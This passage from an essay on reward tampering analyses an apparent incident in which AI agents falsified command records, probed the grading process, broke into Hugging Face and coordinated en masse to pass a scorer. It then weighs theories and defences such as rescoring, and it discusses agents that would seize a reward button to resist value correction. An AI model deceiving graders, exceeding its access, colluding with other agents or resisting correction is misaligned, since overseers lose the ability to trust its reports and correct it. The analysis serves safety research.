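| What the agents did | Link it targeted | Result by July 13 |
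|---|---|---|
| Produced flags without breaking in | None; the reward process stayed intact | Worked, but the agents thought the scorer would reject it |
| Tried to replace the target program with an easier one | The state of the world | They built easier versions but were not seen to get them into use |
| Falsified records of commands as they ran them | Observation and observation function (links 3 and 4) | Worked in small tests, in about 7% of the transcripts |
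| Tried to edit or delete earlier records | Observation (link 3) | No success found |
| Looked for ways to tamper with the grading process | Reward function (link 2) | They extracted information about the scorer |
| Broke into Hugging Face | None directly; they wanted information about the reward function | They gained access but found little that helped them trick the scorer |

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents carried out the attack mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. Many agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. Cotra also told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026) that the agents kept coordinating after they had found the answers. In the written reasoning that Wijk and colleagues saw, whenever agents discussed falsifying records, the aim was to fool the automated scorer, never a human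 reader.

The impossible tasks were something like a natural experiment. An agent that cared only about breaking in through the specified weakness had no reason to continue once it knew this couldn't be done. Many agents still worked for days towards a passing score, which is good evidence that they were aiming at the scorer's verdict and fits the laboratory results. But they never had to choose between actually succeeding and getting a passing score, as they would in Turner's test.

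Some of their behaviour also fits badly with the idea that each agent was maximising its own reward. Agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but from which the others could learn how to cheat. This sacrifice is less striking because those who recruited them looked for agents with little to lose, such as those running out of budget. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in, partly from a general inclination to help their peers. One OpenAI researcher noted that training had taught agents to collaborate in certain cases.

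The falsified records show that even an accurate causal diagram can fail to predict a policy's behaviour, because the policy responds to the causal structure it believes in. The records had no effect on the benchmark score, so a designer with an accurate diagram would have concluded that the agents had nothing to gain by changing them. The agents changed them because they believed the records did affect the score. The Super Mario bug was a different problem, since the designer's diagram was missing an arrow that really existed.

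Wijk and colleagues had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of the material, and they caught it making errors. Copies of the same model made up about 5% of the agents involved. Nearly all the others ran on a model that OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal research prototype not intended for release. The investigators couldn't query that model, and their remit didn't cover how its training had produced the behaviour. They therefore can't say whether training had rewarded similar cheating, and without knowing that, we can't decide between Turner's explanation and Cohen's.

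### Why current-utility evaluation doesn't carry over

A model-free learner doesn't imagine futures and score them, so the policy-gradient rule has no equivalent of the one-index change used in current-utility evaluation. The r in the rule is a number that some program has already computed, and the rule uses it to reinforce an action the policy has already taken.

A developer can do something similar from outside by keeping a clean copy of the reward program and using it to rescore the recorded results of each episode before training on them. The agent would then gain nothing by overwriting its stored reward or editing the working program, but it would still gain by falsifying the recorded results. Rescoring protects the same links as current-utility evaluation, but by changing what training reinforces rather than by telling the policy how to judge its plans. If the policy already aims at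 a passing grade, rescoring won't remove that aim at once, and it can't affect the policy after training ends.

A network may also learn to plan internally. Its learned method of scoring plans would then be somewhere in the weights, where designers don't yet know how to find and edit it reliably, so they couldn't simply replace tomorrow's reward function with today's.

Turner's trash robot and Byrnes's button agent suggest that a policy might come to evaluate plans by its current values without anyone designing it to. Both reject tampering because their current values give the result a low score. But they resemble the protective agent, which resists legitimate corrections for the same reason. In a note to Turner's essay, Quintin Pope writes that the robot would probably want control of the reward button anyway, to prevent people from changing its values in ways it wouldn't endorse. It would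 then seize the button just as an agent that wanted reward would, but for a different reason.

The indifferent agent avoids this conflict by planning as if it will always act on today's reward function. Nothing obvious in ordinary training would lead a policy to make this false assumption. If anything, training on long tasks should favour policies that accurately predict their own later behaviour.

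The diagrams still apply to training if we treat the training algorithm as the agent, as Kenton and colleagues do. If tampering at some link can't affect the rewards used in training, training has no systematic tendency to reinforce it. A policy may still carry tampering over from other tasks, as the model in Denison and colleagues' experiment sometimes did. To know what a policy will aim at, a developer therefore has to examine all of its training, including the documents that taught it what graders are, as well as the diagram of its current task.
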